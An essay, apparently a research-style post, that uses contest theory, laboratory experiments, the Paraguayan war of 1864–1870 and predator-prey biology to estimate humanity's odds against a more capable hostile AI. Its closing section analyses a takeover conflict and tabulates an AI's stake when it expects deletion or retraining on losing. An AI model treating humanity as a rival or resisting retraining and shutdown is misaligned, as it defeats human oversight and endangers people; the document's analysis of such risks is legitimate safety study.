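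This reversal needs an unusual pattern of costs. Betto and Thomas prove that it cannot happen if one side's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's and the damage affects both in the same way. The examples here use a constant ability ratio, which makes one side's costs a fixed multiple of the other's.

An attack on territory is different, because most of the damage comes from the attacker. In Betto and Thomas's model, every unit of the attacker's effort reduces the value of the territory, whoever ends up holding it. If attacking costs at least as much as defending, the attacker wins less than half the time. If a unit of attack also destroys at least as much value as it costs, the attacker wins less than a third of the time. The attacker holds back because a heavier assault would leave less to take.

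Their equations also apply when the attacker is far more able, but the fighting must then be extremely destructive for the defender to have an even chance. A defender one-tenth as able as the attacker, with the same stake, wins 5% of the time if the fighting does no damage. This rises to 50% only when each unit the attacker spends destroys about 31 units of the prize.

Destruction doesn't always favour the weaker side. *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, by Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak, studies a raffle-like contest in which the stronger side has a head start instead of more effective effort. The weaker side exerts at least as much effort as the stronger, because it has to make up for the head start, but it never becomes the more likely winner. When effort destroys part of the prize, the contest can be either more or less even than with a fixed prize. Destruction also protects a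 defender only if the attacker wants the territory in good condition. An attacker that only wants its rival gone loses nothing from the damage, so it has no reason to hold back.

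## What happens when the weaker side has nothing left to spend?

The weaker side can't spend more than it has, even when a high stake gives it a reason to. Suppose its rival is a hundred times as able and has a stake of 100. In the raffle, a weaker side with a stake of 10,000 would want to spend 2,500, and would then win half the time. If it has only 100 to spend, it wins 10% of the time, and this would be true even if its stake were ten million.

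A side can spend no more than its budget cap, B, however much it values winning. The cap matters especially in a fight for survival, because a side then has unusually little reason to hold anything back.

### Why a fight for survival uses up the budget

A side that is destroyed has no use for its savings, so spending them is a loss only if it survives. A short calculation gives the smallest stake at which it will spend everything.

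Let L be what survival would be worth to the weaker side with its whole budget gone, measured in the same units as the budget. If it spends x and survives with probability p, then

expected result = p × (L + B − x)

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) uses a similar assumption in a model where two sides fight over everything they produce. The loser gets nothing, so each side weights the cost of another weapon by its own chance of winning.

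In the raffle, the last 1% of the budget raises the chance of survival by about p(1 − p) percentage points, which is worth 1% of p(1 − p)·L. It costs 1% of B, but only with probability p. The p cancels, and the side spends everything it has if

(1 − p)·L > B

With a 10% chance of survival and a budget of 100, L has to be only a little over 111 for the weaker side to spend everything. This means the weaker side has to value survival itself only slightly more than it would value also having its whole budget left. Under the standard model, its stake would have to exceed 1,111, because it would count the cost whether or not it survived, instead of only in the one case in ten where it survives.

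The standard model's limit on spending also disappears. In that model, a side with a 1% chance of survival would spend at most 1% of what survival is worth to it. Now it would spend almost half, if it had that much.

The budget must exclude the food and shelter people need during the conflict, since they are fighting to stay alive. People who expect to die may also want to leave something to relatives who will survive. If defeat means poverty or occupation instead of death, savings keep much of their value and the standard model is more accurate.

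### The square-root rule

Once the weaker side is certain to spend B, only the stronger side has a decision to make. Its best reply in the raffle is the one derived earlier, with B in place of x:

y = √(B·V/A) − B/A

V is the stronger side's stake. The two sides' effective efforts then add up to

B + A·y = √(A·B·V)

and the weaker side's chance of winning is its share of that total:

p = B / √(A·B·V) = √(B/(A·V))

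The result does not depend on the weaker side's stake. When A, B and V all equal 100, the weaker side's chance of winning is √(1/100), or 10%. The stronger side spends 9, which counts as 900 against the weaker side's 100.

The next table keeps the rival's ability ratio and stake at 100 and varies the weaker side's budget. The second column uses the standard model's costs. If unspent savings have no value to a contestant who dies, the budget runs out at lower stakes.

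| Weaker side's budget (B) | Stake above which it spends everything | Stronger side spends | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 25 | 526 | 4.8 | 5% |
| 100 | 1,111 | 9 | 10% |
| 400 | 2,500 | 16 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 25 | 50% |
| 6,400 | 40,000 | 16 | 80% |

Doubling the chance of winning takes four times the budget, so a side with a very small budget wins more often than its share of the resources would suggest. A side with a budget of 1 has one-hundredth of the resources of a side with a budget of 100, but a tenth of its chance of winning. This is because the stronger side has only 100 at stake and spends little on beating such a weak opponent.

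The stronger side's stake still matters. If it rises from 100 to 10,000, the stronger side spends 99 instead of 9, and the weaker side's chance drops from 10% to 1%. Doubling both stakes left the odds unchanged in the uncapped raffle, but here it lowers the weaker side's chance from 10% to 7%, because only the stronger side can spend more in response.

A larger stake can still help the weaker side if the rival commits first. With a stake of 1,500, the weaker side would give up if it saw the rival spend 15, because its first unit of effort would then bring in no more than it cost. The rival would keep 85 for certain, more than the 81 it averages by fighting. If the weaker side's stake were 10,000, the rival would have to spend 100, its own entire stake, to make it give up. The rival does better to fight, so the weaker side keeps its 10% chance.

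A high stake also gives a side reason to raise its cap before the fighting starts, by borrowing, conscripting or finding allies. The formula treats the cap, B, as fixed, so it applies to a side that has already exhausted those options.

The stronger side may have a cap too. If its budget is C and both sides spend everything, the weaker side's chance is

p = B / (B + A·C)

Neither side's stake appears in this formula. With budgets of 100 each and a rival a hundred times as able, the weaker side wins about 1% of the time. However, the stronger side spends its whole budget only if its stake is large, a little over 10,000 in this example. If humanity and a hostile AI both spent everything they had, the odds would depend on their resources and abilities, not on how much each valued winning.

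### Caps and decisive contests

The square-root rule depends on luck playing a large part in the result. For example, two equally able sides might each have a stake of 100, but one has a budget of only 10 and the other has plenty. In the raffle, the poorer side spends 10, the richer side spends about 22, and the poorer side wins 32% of the time.

In an all-pay auction, the richer side can win for certain by spending just over 10. It does so 90% of the time and otherwise spends a random smaller amount. The poorer side stays out 90% of the time and wins about once in 200 contests. Together, the two sides spend an average of 10, compared with about 32 in the raffle.

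Che and Gale (1997), in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*, conclude that when lobbyists have limited budgets, a lower r can lead to more waste than a higher one, even though money then has less influence on the decision. In the example above, a decisive contest makes a small budget nearly useless, so the richer side faces little competition. Che and Gale also warn that total spending can understate the cost of a contest, since lobbyists who have to borrow, for example, pay more than they spend on lobbying.

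A rival's limited budget can also lead a side with money to spare to spend less. In *All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints*, Kotowski and Li (2011) find that this can happen when budgets tighten in an auction between two bidders who don't know each other's budgets.

In the hundred-to-one example, where the weaker side has a stake of 10,000 and a budget of 100, the all-pay auction cuts its chance of winning from 10% to about 1 in 20,000. Without the budget limit, it would have won half the time under either rule. So a decisive contest harms a side with a very high stake mainly because its budget is limited. The other side can work out the most the weaker side could spend and spend slightly more.

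### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. He explained that they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it (Heley, 2022, *The Paradox of Power*, a worked version of the equations). A poor side that concentrates on production adds only a little to the pool and then loses most of it. If it fights instead, it can take a share of the richer side's output. The richer side loses more by diverting resources to fighting, because its own production makes up most of the pool.

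Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve a simple version in which both sides are equally productive and equally effective at fighting. Each side puts the same amount into fighting, r/(r + 1) times the average of their resources. With r = 1 and resources of 100 and 200, each spends 75, which is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources and three-eighths of the richer side's. They then split the output equally, although the poorer side began with a third of the total resources.

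This lasts until the poorer side has nothing left to add. Under the paper's conditions, that happens when the richer side has (r + 2)/r times the poorer side's resources, or three times as much when r is 1. The table shows what happens on either side of that point when the poorer side has resources of 100.

| Richer side's resources | Poorer side's share of all resources | Share of its own resources that the poorer side spends on fighting | Share that the richer side spends | Poorer side's share of output |
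|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 33% | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 300 | 25% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 100% | 23% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100% | 9% | 10% |

Hirshleifer distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows. The first three rows show the strong form, though trivially in the first, where the sides start equal. The last two show the weak form, and in them the poorer side's share of output is the square root of its share of the resources. The square-root rule therefore doesn't depend on a fixed prize. It appears again here because one side has reached its limit and the other responds with as few resources as it can.

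The paradox disappears when conflict is decisive enough. A higher r makes a lead in fighting effort more valuable, so both sides put more into fighting, and the poorer side reaches its limit at a smaller gap in resources. At r = 4, the poorer side has put everything into fighting once the richer side has one and a half times its resources. Beyond that ratio, only the richer side can add effort.

With resources of 100 and 1,000, the poorer side's share of output falls from 30% at r = 1 to 15% at r = 2. At about r = 3 its share is 9%, the same as its share of the starting resources. At r = 4 it gets 6%, so the richer side ends with a larger share than it started with. The poorer side spends everything in all of these cases.

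Garfinkel and Skaperdas also show that a side that is worse at producing can have the advantage in fighting, because it gives up less output for each weapon. With r = 1, if one side is four times as productive as the other, the less productive side fields twice as many weapons and wins two times out of three. Lower productivity has the same effect as a larger stake when V is measured in a side's own cost of effort. They caution that the strong form of this result need not hold when each side's production makes the other's more valuable.

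The paradox applies less to a war of survival than its name suggests, because most of the poorer side's gain in the model is plunder. A side that only wants to survive has no interest in its enemy's output, and an enemy that wants to destroy it may not care how much the fighting reduces output.

### What happened in the laboratory

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model with 279 people in 24 experiments. Participants chose how much to put into production and how much into fighting over the result. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others had a random partner each round.

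Choices were much closer to the model's equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome, in which everyone would have produced more and fought less. People drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially with fixed partners and by the sixteenth round, which suggests that they were learning to trust each other. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) report in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* that the experiment supported the paradox.

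Baik and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of budgets. Groups of three people competed in a raffle for 180 tokens, 25 times in a row. The equilibrium bid was 40, so budgets of 90, 180 and 540 tokens should all have produced the same bids.

| Budget per round | Average bid | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46 | 52% |
| 180 | 70 | 39% |
| 540 | 46 | 8% |

The smallest budget, 90 tokens, held some people back. About one bid in eight in that group was at the limit, and when the budget was 180, 29% of bids were above 90. The fall in bids at 540 needs another explanation, because nobody in that group was short of tokens. In a further treatment, people had a budget of 180 plus a fixed payment that they could not bid. They bid less than people with 180 alone, and about as much as people with 540. People who already had plenty seem to have cared less about winning more.

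In the experiment, the share of resources committed to conflict fell steadily as resources grew, even where the budget should not have mattered. Everyone in a group had the same budget, so the experiment doesn't show how poorer contestants fight richer ones.

In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) gave people different starting resources and let them bargain, with a winner-take-all contest if they failed to agree. Most invested more in preparing for the contest than the theoretical optimum, yet many compromised even when fighting would have paid better. Disadvantaged players seem to react less aggressively to unequal resources than to unequal ability. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues compared several sources of inequality in two-player contests, and only unequal ability made the disadvantaged players compete much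 more aggressively than their opponents.

### When defeat is ruinous

Baik and colleagues attribute the low bids of their richest participants to risk aversion, which here means that each further token is worth less to a person than the one before. Because effort is a gamble, risk aversion can make a contestant fight less, but whether it does depends on what happens to the loser.

Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, find that under limited liability, when a loser is no worse off for having spent more, the more risk-averse side always has the better chance of winning. Much the same applies when losing means death, because spending then reduces only what a survivor has left, and a risk-averse contestant cares more about surviving than about having plenty left.

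Suppose a contestant has almost no chance of winning, no budget cap, and savings that are worthless if it dies. If it were risk-neutral, it would commit half of what survival is worth to it. If it were risk-averse enough to value four times as much wealth only twice as highly, it would commit two-thirds.

Skaperdas and Gan find no single answer when liability is not limited. Effort then makes a bad outcome worse, because a defeated side has to live on what it saved. A country that expects occupation and hunger might sensibly keep its grain instead of feeding an army with it. But the fear of losing still encourages effort.

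If the weaker side is already spending its whole budget, being more willing to fight can't improve its chances. Risk aversion matters most for a side that still has resources it could hold back.

### Paraguay, 1864–1870

Few countries have come as close to exhausting themselves as Paraguay did in the War of the Triple Alliance against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. Paraguay began fighting in late 1864, after Brazil intervened in Uruguay, and invaded Argentina in 1865.

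Historians put Paraguay's population before the war at about 300,000 to 450,000. Brazil's census of 1872 counted about 9.9 million people, and Argentina's census of 1869 about 1.8 million. The alliance therefore had about 25 to 40 times as many people as Paraguay.

The armies in the field were much closer in size. At Tuyutí in May 1866, one of the largest battles of the war, about 24,000 Paraguayans attacked roughly 35,000 allied soldiers. Paraguay raised an army early in the war that is estimated at between just under 40,000 and about 80,000 men. Even the low estimate is close to a tenth of the population. Brazil sent perhaps 120,000 to 150,000 men over the whole war, well under 2% of its population. This is the pattern Hirshleifer described, in which the smaller side commits a far larger share of what it has.

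About half the Paraguayans who attacked at Tuyutí were killed or wounded, and Paraguay could not replace them with men of the same quality. It drafted old men and boys and melted down church bells to make cannon. The allies took the capital, Asunción, in January 1869. That August, at Acosta Ñu, about 20,000 allied troops defeated a Paraguayan force of a few thousand, many of them children. The war ended in March 1870, when Brazilian soldiers killed Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López. Paraguay survived as a state but lost a large part of the territory it had claimed.

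Scholars still disagree about how many people died. Vera Blinn Reber argued in 1988 that Paraguay lost between about 9% and 18% of its population. In 1999, Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast used a newly found census from 1870 to estimate the loss at 60% to 69%. Much of the difference arises because Reber assumed a considerably smaller population before the war. She and the geographer Jan Kleinpenning also questioned whether a census taken amid such disorder could have counted everyone. Disease and hunger killed many more people than battle did, so even an exact death toll would not measure how much effort Paraguay put into fighting.

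Paraguay shows that a country can go on fighting long after it has any realistic chance of winning, until it has almost nobody left to send. It's less clear that a high stake was the reason. The allies' treaty of 1865 promised to respect Paraguay's independence, but it also required López's removal and awarded disputed land to Brazil and Argentina. When the text became public in 1866, many Paraguayans concluded that the allies meant to carve up their country. But López had far more to lose from peace than most of his subjects did. He punished deserters and their families, and in 1868 he had hundreds of suspected conspirators executed. So some of Paraguay's effort may reflect López's own stake and his power to coerce, more than a general belief that defeat meant death.

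The river fortress of Humaitá, the surrounding swamps, and cholera in the allied camps also help explain the war's length. People also remember Paraguay because its case was so extreme, while weak countries that gave in early get much less attention. A single defeat is weak evidence of the odds, because a side with a 4% chance of winning and a side with a 30% chance both usually lose.

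## Do people and animals fight harder when they have more to lose?

Laboratory experimenters can set each side's ability and stake separately, which is impossible in a war. The stakes are small, usually a few euros, but the rules can match those of the models exactly.

### A stronger rival and a larger prize

March and Sahm had 192 students play 30 rounds of a raffle against changing opponents. Each player had 600 points to spend per round, and some players got one ticket per point while others got two. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, in the last ten. The table gives the average effort in the later rounds of each part, with the predicted effort in brackets.

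| Player | Prize of 200 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Facing an equal | 60 (50) | 260 (250) |
| Weaker player | 54 (44) | 191 (222) |
| Stronger player | 59 (44) | 259 (222) |

The theory predicts that both players in an unequal pair will spend a ninth less than equals do. The stronger players hardly cut back. The weaker ones spent 10% less than equals when the prize was small and 27% less when it was large, so the larger prize seemed to discourage them more.

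The effect of the larger prize is less certain than those averages suggest. With the large prize, weaker players spent an average of 155 points in the first three rounds and 230 in the last three, when they spent only 10% less than equals. Practice may explain some of the increase, but the people in the weaker role had also changed. March and Sahm had measured everyone's willingness to take risks beforehand, and they gave the weaker role first to the more cautious half and then to the bolder half. After they adjusted for caution, weaker players still spent about 65 points less than equals, but ten rounds are too few to tell how much of that gap would have lasted.

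March and Sahm suggest that favourites keep spending because they expect to win and would be more disappointed to lose. In their equations, this disappointment has the same effect as a higher stake. If the weaker player's effort is 191 and its rival's is 259, the weaker player's stake would be about a quarter smaller, although both are playing for the same money. Being the underdog may lower a person's stake, because an expected defeat hurts less. This is plausible for a loss of €10, but expecting to be killed presumably doesn't make death a smaller loss.

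The larger prize raised both players' stakes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only the weaker side has more to lose. The model predicts that raising both stakes fivefold will raise both efforts fivefold and leave the odds unchanged. In the experiment, the stronger players spent 4.4 times as much and the weaker ones 3.5 times as much. At those average efforts, the weaker player's chance of winning would fall from 32% to 27%.

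Results from other experiments differ on who gets discouraged. March and Sahm report that Rockenbach and Waligora found the same one-sided pattern when one player was twice as able as the other, but that both players reduced their effort when one was four times as able. Fonseca found that both reduced their effort at an ability ratio of 7 to 3, though the prize was only 20 pence. Fallucchi and colleagues found that the less able players competed harder than their opponents.

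### Playing to keep a prize

In *Property Rights and Loss Aversion in Contests*, Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2018) kept the prize the same for everyone and changed only whether people were playing to win it or to keep it. The most direct test of unequal stakes would instead give two equally able people different prizes, say 100 and 200, and check whether the second spends twice as much as the first.

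The 176 students played a raffle in the same pairs for 25 rounds. The prize was 180 tokens, and the standard model predicts a bid of 45 tokens regardless of how the experimenters describe the prize.

| Situation | Average bid |
|---|---|
| Neither player has a prize, and the winner gets one | 53.7 |
| One player has the prize and the other tries to take it: the holder | 65.9 |
| One player has the prize and the other tries to take it: the challenger | 59.4 |
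| Both players have a prize, and the loser gives it up | 71.9 |

Loss aversion is people's tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If giving up a prize feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, the holder has twice as much at stake as the challenger and should bid 80 to the challenger's 40. The actual bids were 66 and 59, a ratio of 1.11, which would give the holder about a 53% chance of winning. The difference was only marginally significant in a simple test, though it was clearer after Chowdhury and colleagues adjusted for age, attitude to risk and earlier play.

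Pairs in which both players had something to lose bid about a third more than pairs in which neither did. This departs from the rule that a possible loss of 100 and a possible gain of 100 create the same stake. But when only one player had something to lose, the challenger bid about as much as that player. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that some people are spiteful, meaning they enjoy finishing ahead of their opponent. In their model, moderate spite is enough to make challengers bid more than people do when neither player holds a prize.

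Loss aversion can also reduce effort. In *Loss Aversion and Rent-Seeking*, Kong (2008) found that people who were more averse to losses spent less in contests. In an ordinary raffle, the money spent on tickets is a certain loss, while the prize is only a possible gain. Loss aversion therefore encourages effort when people are defending what they have, but discourages it when they see the effort itself as the loss.

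In another experiment, a game designed to study fear, either of two people could strike first to prevent the other from attacking. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reports that 19% struck first when an attack would have cost them 500 yen, half of what they had. In two earlier studies by the same researchers, an attack would have cost people 1,000 yen, two-thirds of what they had, and 50% and 30% struck first. This fits the idea that people defend themselves more when they have more to lose, but the studies may have differed in other ways, and the paper calls for an experiment that varies the damage directly.

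### Attackers and defenders

In most laboratory contests between people, both sides want the same thing. *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which one side attacks and the other can only defend. Each person in two groups of three received 20 units and chose how much to put into their group's fighting fund. Contributions were not returned. If the attackers' fund was larger, they took everything the defenders had kept. Otherwise, both groups kept what they had left.

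The experiments involved 276 people in 46 pairs of groups. In the basic version, attackers each put in about 7.7 units and defenders about 10.6, and 22.5% of attacks succeeded.

The rules alone give defenders more reason to spend than attackers. A defender that loses forfeits whatever it held back, so saving is worthwhile only if it survives, as in the fights for survival described earlier. An attacker keeps its savings even if the attack fails. De Dreu and colleagues calculate that purely self-interested groups, each acting as a single player, would put in 7.25 units per person when defending and 5.41 when attacking, or about a third more for the defenders. The real defenders also put in about a third more than the real attackers. Both sides spent far more than the calculation predicts, but the difference between them can be explained without loss aversion, which would make people fight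 harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

The paper's preferred calculation instead has all six people decide separately. The paper compares actual contributions with predicted averages of 10.15 for attackers and 9.77 for defenders, and concludes that attackers invested too little. But the strategies it lists average only about 3.4 and 3.3 units per person, so the larger figures appear to be totals for a group of three. If so, the attackers invested more than twice as much as this calculation predicts.

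The low success rate of attacks is harder to explain by self-interest, since the two calculations predict rates of 38% and 32%. De Dreu and colleagues attribute it to poor coordination. An attack is worthwhile only if enough people join in at once, and more people contributed nothing in attacking groups than in defending groups. When group members could fine each other, attackers contributed more but still won only 24% of the time. When they decided in turn and could see each other's choices, their success rate rose from 20% to 35%, so part of the defenders' advantage came from the attackers' disorganisation.

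Coordination isn't an issue when one person attacks another. *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) combined three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, who had 10 units each. Defenders survived 66% of the time. If people could invest fractions of a unit, self-interested defenders would survive 63% of the time, because attackers would stay out in 37% of rounds. In the experiments, attackers also stayed out more often than defenders did, but they invested about as much as defenders when they took part.

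Later experiments used the same rules. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024) tested the one-on-one version in 51 countries, where each unit was worth a minute's average local wage. People invested more against opponents from their own country than against foreigners, although the money at stake was the same. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (2022) tested groups and added a random risk of losing whatever people had not invested. More people then joined in attacks, as we would expect if people spend more freely when they are less likely to keep their savings.

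In all of these experiments, the prize is the same size for both sides, because the attacker wins exactly what the defender loses. The two sides are also equally able, except that defenders survive a tie.

Outside the laboratory, De Dreu and colleagues estimate that states trying to change the status quo succeeded in about 28% of their disputes with states defending it, and that hostile takeovers of companies succeeded about 40% of the time. The figure for states depends heavily on counting stalemates as failures. Neither side won in 985 of the 1,057 disputes counted as failed attacks. In the disputes with a clear winner, the attacking state won 163 times and the defending state 72 times. A stalemate is often good enough for a defender that only wants to keep what it has, but these figures don't show that defenders usually win fights. They also don't separate the effect of stakes from that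 of strength, because attackers choose their targets.

### Darts players with a stronger opponent

Professional sport offers much larger prizes, and opponents who differ in ability by known amounts. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Darts suits the question because players take turns and can't interfere with each other, so each score reflects only that player's own performance. Brox and Goller measured ability by a player's average score per three darts over the previous two years, and performance by the same average over the first nine darts of each game.

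On average, the favourite's ability was only 5.5% higher than the underdog's, but favourites won two-thirds of the time because a small advantage adds up over the many throws in a match. If the chance of winning were proportional to ability, as it is to tickets in a raffle, the favourite would have to be about twice as able as the underdog to win that often.

When the gap in ability widened by a typical amount (one standard deviation, or about 5 percentage points), the underdog scored about 0.75 points less per three darts and the favourite about 0.25 points more. The two players usually differed by about 5 points, so these changes are noticeable but not large. As in March and Sahm's laboratory, a wider gap discouraged only the weaker side. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may play worse in close matches because they feel more pressure. Such effects make it hard to judge effort from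 scores, since an underdog who plays badly may be nervous instead of discouraged.

Starting a darts match helped underdogs offset the effect, because the player who starts never has fewer throws than the opponent and sometimes has more. Underdogs who started scored about 0.7 points better than those who didn't, roughly equal to the drop in their score when the gap widened by a typical amount. Favourites didn't play measurably worse when the underdog started.

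Brox and Goller also looked at something close to a change in one side's stake. Winning a match earns a player the chance to win the next one, and that chance is worth less if the next opponent is strong. The chance matters more to the favourite, who is more likely to go far in the tournament. When the next opponent looked stronger, favourites played worse in their current match, while underdogs showed no clear response. By the simpler of two estimates, a typical difference in the next opponent's strength lowered the favourite's score by about 0.25 points. So the stake seems to have a small effect on how well professionals play.

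The gap in ability was more extreme in golf when Tiger Woods played. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) compared tournaments he entered with ones he missed, and found that other leading players did worse when he was there. According to Brox and Goller, earlier studies of this kind suggested that underdogs do worse only when the gap is large, but in darts even moderate gaps had an effect.

### The rabbit and the fox

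A rabbit chased by a fox has much more to lose than the fox, because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that this is why rabbits run faster than foxes. Biologists call this idea the life–dinner principle.

Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle is about natural selection, not how hard an individual animal tries. A rabbit that loses the race never breeds again, while a fox that loses misses a meal and can still have cubs later. Genes that make rabbits slow therefore disappear faster than genes that make foxes slow, so rabbits should improve more quickly over many generations. In the terms used here, the high stake gradually reduces the gap in ability, A.

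The life–dinner principle works through the deaths of slower rabbits, so it doesn't help a rabbit that is already being chased. That rabbit's ability is fixed, and it can only choose how hard to run. Selection may well have shaped that choice too, because rabbits that saved their energy while a fox was catching up left few descendants. But a population cannot improve through selection before it first faces a dangerous enemy, or if it would not survive a single defeat.

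The principle has exceptions even among animals. Dawkins and Krebs noted that selection on prey is weak if the predator is rare, because most prey never meet one. Brodie and Brodie (1999), in *Predator-Prey Arms Races*, added that dangerous prey can put the predator's life at risk too. For example, a garter snake may die if it swallows a newt that is too poisonous for it. A predator that keeps failing will also starve, so each meal matters more as it gets hungrier. Abrams (1986), in *Adaptive Responses of Predators to Prey and Prey to Predators*, questioned the idea of an arms race. In his models, prey usually evolve better defences when predators improve, but predators don't reliably improve in response to better-defended prey.

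Measurements of wild animals show that prey can remain weaker than their predators. *Biomechanics of Predator–Prey Arms Race in Lion, Zebra, Cheetah and Impala* (Wilson and colleagues, 2018) compared lions with zebras and cheetahs with impalas in Botswana, using muscle samples and collars that recorded the animals' movements. The predators' muscles were 20% more powerful than their prey's, and the predators could accelerate 37% faster and slow down 72% faster.

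Prey escape partly because they choose when to turn, and the predator can only react. An animal running at full speed can't turn sharply, so its path is easy to predict. In simulations by Wilson and colleagues, prey were more likely to survive slower chases, where they could make full use of their ability to turn. So running as fast as possible isn't always a zebra's best way to stay alive, even though its life is at stake. The simulations also indicated that a predator has to be more athletic than its prey to catch enough to live on.

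De Dreu and colleagues found that mammals that hunt in groups, such as wolves, lions and killer whales, succeed about a third of the time when they hunt prey that mainly fights back instead of running away. The failed hunts show that a weaker animal often survives, but not how much of this is due to effort. Some of the prey may also have been stronger than their hunters.

### Fights over food, mates and territory

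Animals of the same species also fight each other, and biologists' models of these fights are much closer to contest theory. In *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour* (1987), Enquist and Leimar treat a fight as a way for each animal to find out which of them is stronger. Every push or bite uses energy or risks injury, but it also gives both animals a little more information. An animal gives up once it is sufficiently sure that it is the weaker one.

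An animal that values the prize more should demand stronger evidence that it is weaker before it gives up, so it will fight for longer, use more energy, risk more injury and win more often. Fights should last longest when the animals are evenly matched, because each exchange then reveals little about which is stronger. If one animal is much stronger, a few exchanges are enough to reveal this, and the weaker animal will usually retreat early even if it values the prize highly.

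Enquist and Leimar explain in *The Evolution of Fatal Fighting* (1990) why some animals don't retreat. In a dangerous fight, most animals mainly risk their future chances of breeding. An animal with little future beyond the present fight has little to protect by giving up, which raises its stake in the fight, and it should be willing to risk death. In some species of fig wasp, for example, males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, and they fight each other to the death.

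Other wasps provide a test of unequal stakes. Females of some species lay their eggs on a caterpillar and defend it against other females. Chowdhury and colleagues cite several studies of these fights. Two of them (Humphries and colleagues, 2006, and Stockermans and Hardy, 2013) found that the wasps that valued the caterpillar most fought harder and won more often. Stokkebo and Hardy (2000) linked this value to the number of eggs a female was carrying. A female with many eggs ready to lay has more use for a caterpillar than one with few. This is better evidence on one-sided stakes than most of the laboratory experiments with people, although the number of eggs a wasp carries may also be related to its general condition.

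In fish that live in groups, the effect of a high stake can be hard to tell from the effect of an even contest. Braga Goncalves and Radford (2019), in *Experimental evidence that intruder and group member attributes affect outgroup defence*, placed female intruders of different sizes in the territories of cichlid fish. Dominant females defended most against large intruders, and subordinate females against intruders of their own size and rank. Each female may have fought hardest against the intruder most likely to take her place, which would be an effect of the stake. But extra effort also changes the outcome most against an intruder of her own size, so contest theory would predict the same behaviour even if every intruder threatened her equally.

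### How large the gaps in ability were

All this evidence comes from fairly even contests. In the laboratory, one player was at most about four times as able as the other. Darts favourites won about two-thirds of the time, as a player twice as able as the opponent would if the chance of winning were proportional to ability. The predators that Wilson and colleagues measured outperformed their prey by 20% to 72%, depending on the measure.

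Differences in stakes were also small where they could be estimated. The bids in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment imply that the side with something to lose had a stake 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as the other side's. No experiment described here gave a much weaker player a much larger stake, which is the case that matters for the rule that v must match A.

Discouragement is still mild at a strength ratio of four. In a raffle with equal stakes, the weaker side would spend 64% of what it would spend against an equally strong opponent, compared with about 4% at a ratio of a hundred.

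Larger gaps between contestants are missing from the evidence because the contests that happen often enough to study are mostly ones in which the weaker side has a reasonable chance. Sports tournaments admit only players who have qualified, animals often avoid fighting an opponent that is obviously stronger, and a predator that caught its prey every time would soon run out of food.

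## Would humanity have more at stake than a hostile AI?

Humanity would probably have more at stake than an AI with a limited goal. But it might have no more at stake, and perhaps less, than an AI that could always use more resources, expected deletion if it lost, and would give up little by fighting. The weaker side's odds depend on the stake ratio, v, so we can't judge humanity's position from its own stake alone.

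### What humanity stands to lose

If an AI's victory would kill everyone, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. On some ethical views the loss also includes every later generation, and those people could greatly outnumber the ones alive now. Other views give little or no weight to people who would never exist. In a contest, future people add to the stake only as far as people alive today would make sacrifices for them. (Whether people would act together on even their own stake is a separate problem.)

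Humanity has less at stake if defeat would leave people alive but without power. Someone who expects a tolerable life under an AI's control has less reason to resist than someone who expects to be killed.

Counting the distant future doesn't necessarily raise v, because the AI may want to control it too. Suppose humanity's stake is 1,000 and the AI's is 100, so v is 10. If control of the distant future is worth another 100,000 to each side, measured in that side's own effort, the stakes become 101,000 and 100,100, and v falls to about 1. Against an AI ten times as able, humanity's chance of winning a raffle then drops from 50% to 9%, even though its stake has grown about a hundredfold.

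### What an AI stands to lose

An AI's stake depends on its goal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use "goal" to mean only that a system's actions tend to bring about certain states of affairs, with no suggestion that the system feels anything. On that definition, an AI's stake is

value of achieving the goal × (chance of achieving it after winning − chance of achieving it after losing)

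The value is again in units of the AI's own effort. The table gives invented examples, with humanity's stake fixed at 1,000.

| Situation | Worth of winning to the AI | Worth of losing | AI's stake | Humanity's chance if A = 10 | Humanity's chance if A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limited goal that the AI would probably achieve anyway | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 67% |
| The AI keeps a fairly good outcome even if it loses | 100 | 60 | 40 | 71% | 20% |
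| Deletion or retraining if it loses | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 9% |
| Deletion if it loses, and a goal that more resources always serve better | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 9% | 1% |

Retraining can be as bad for the AI's goal as deletion. If developers change what the AI pursues, it will no longer work towards the original goal, even though it still exists.

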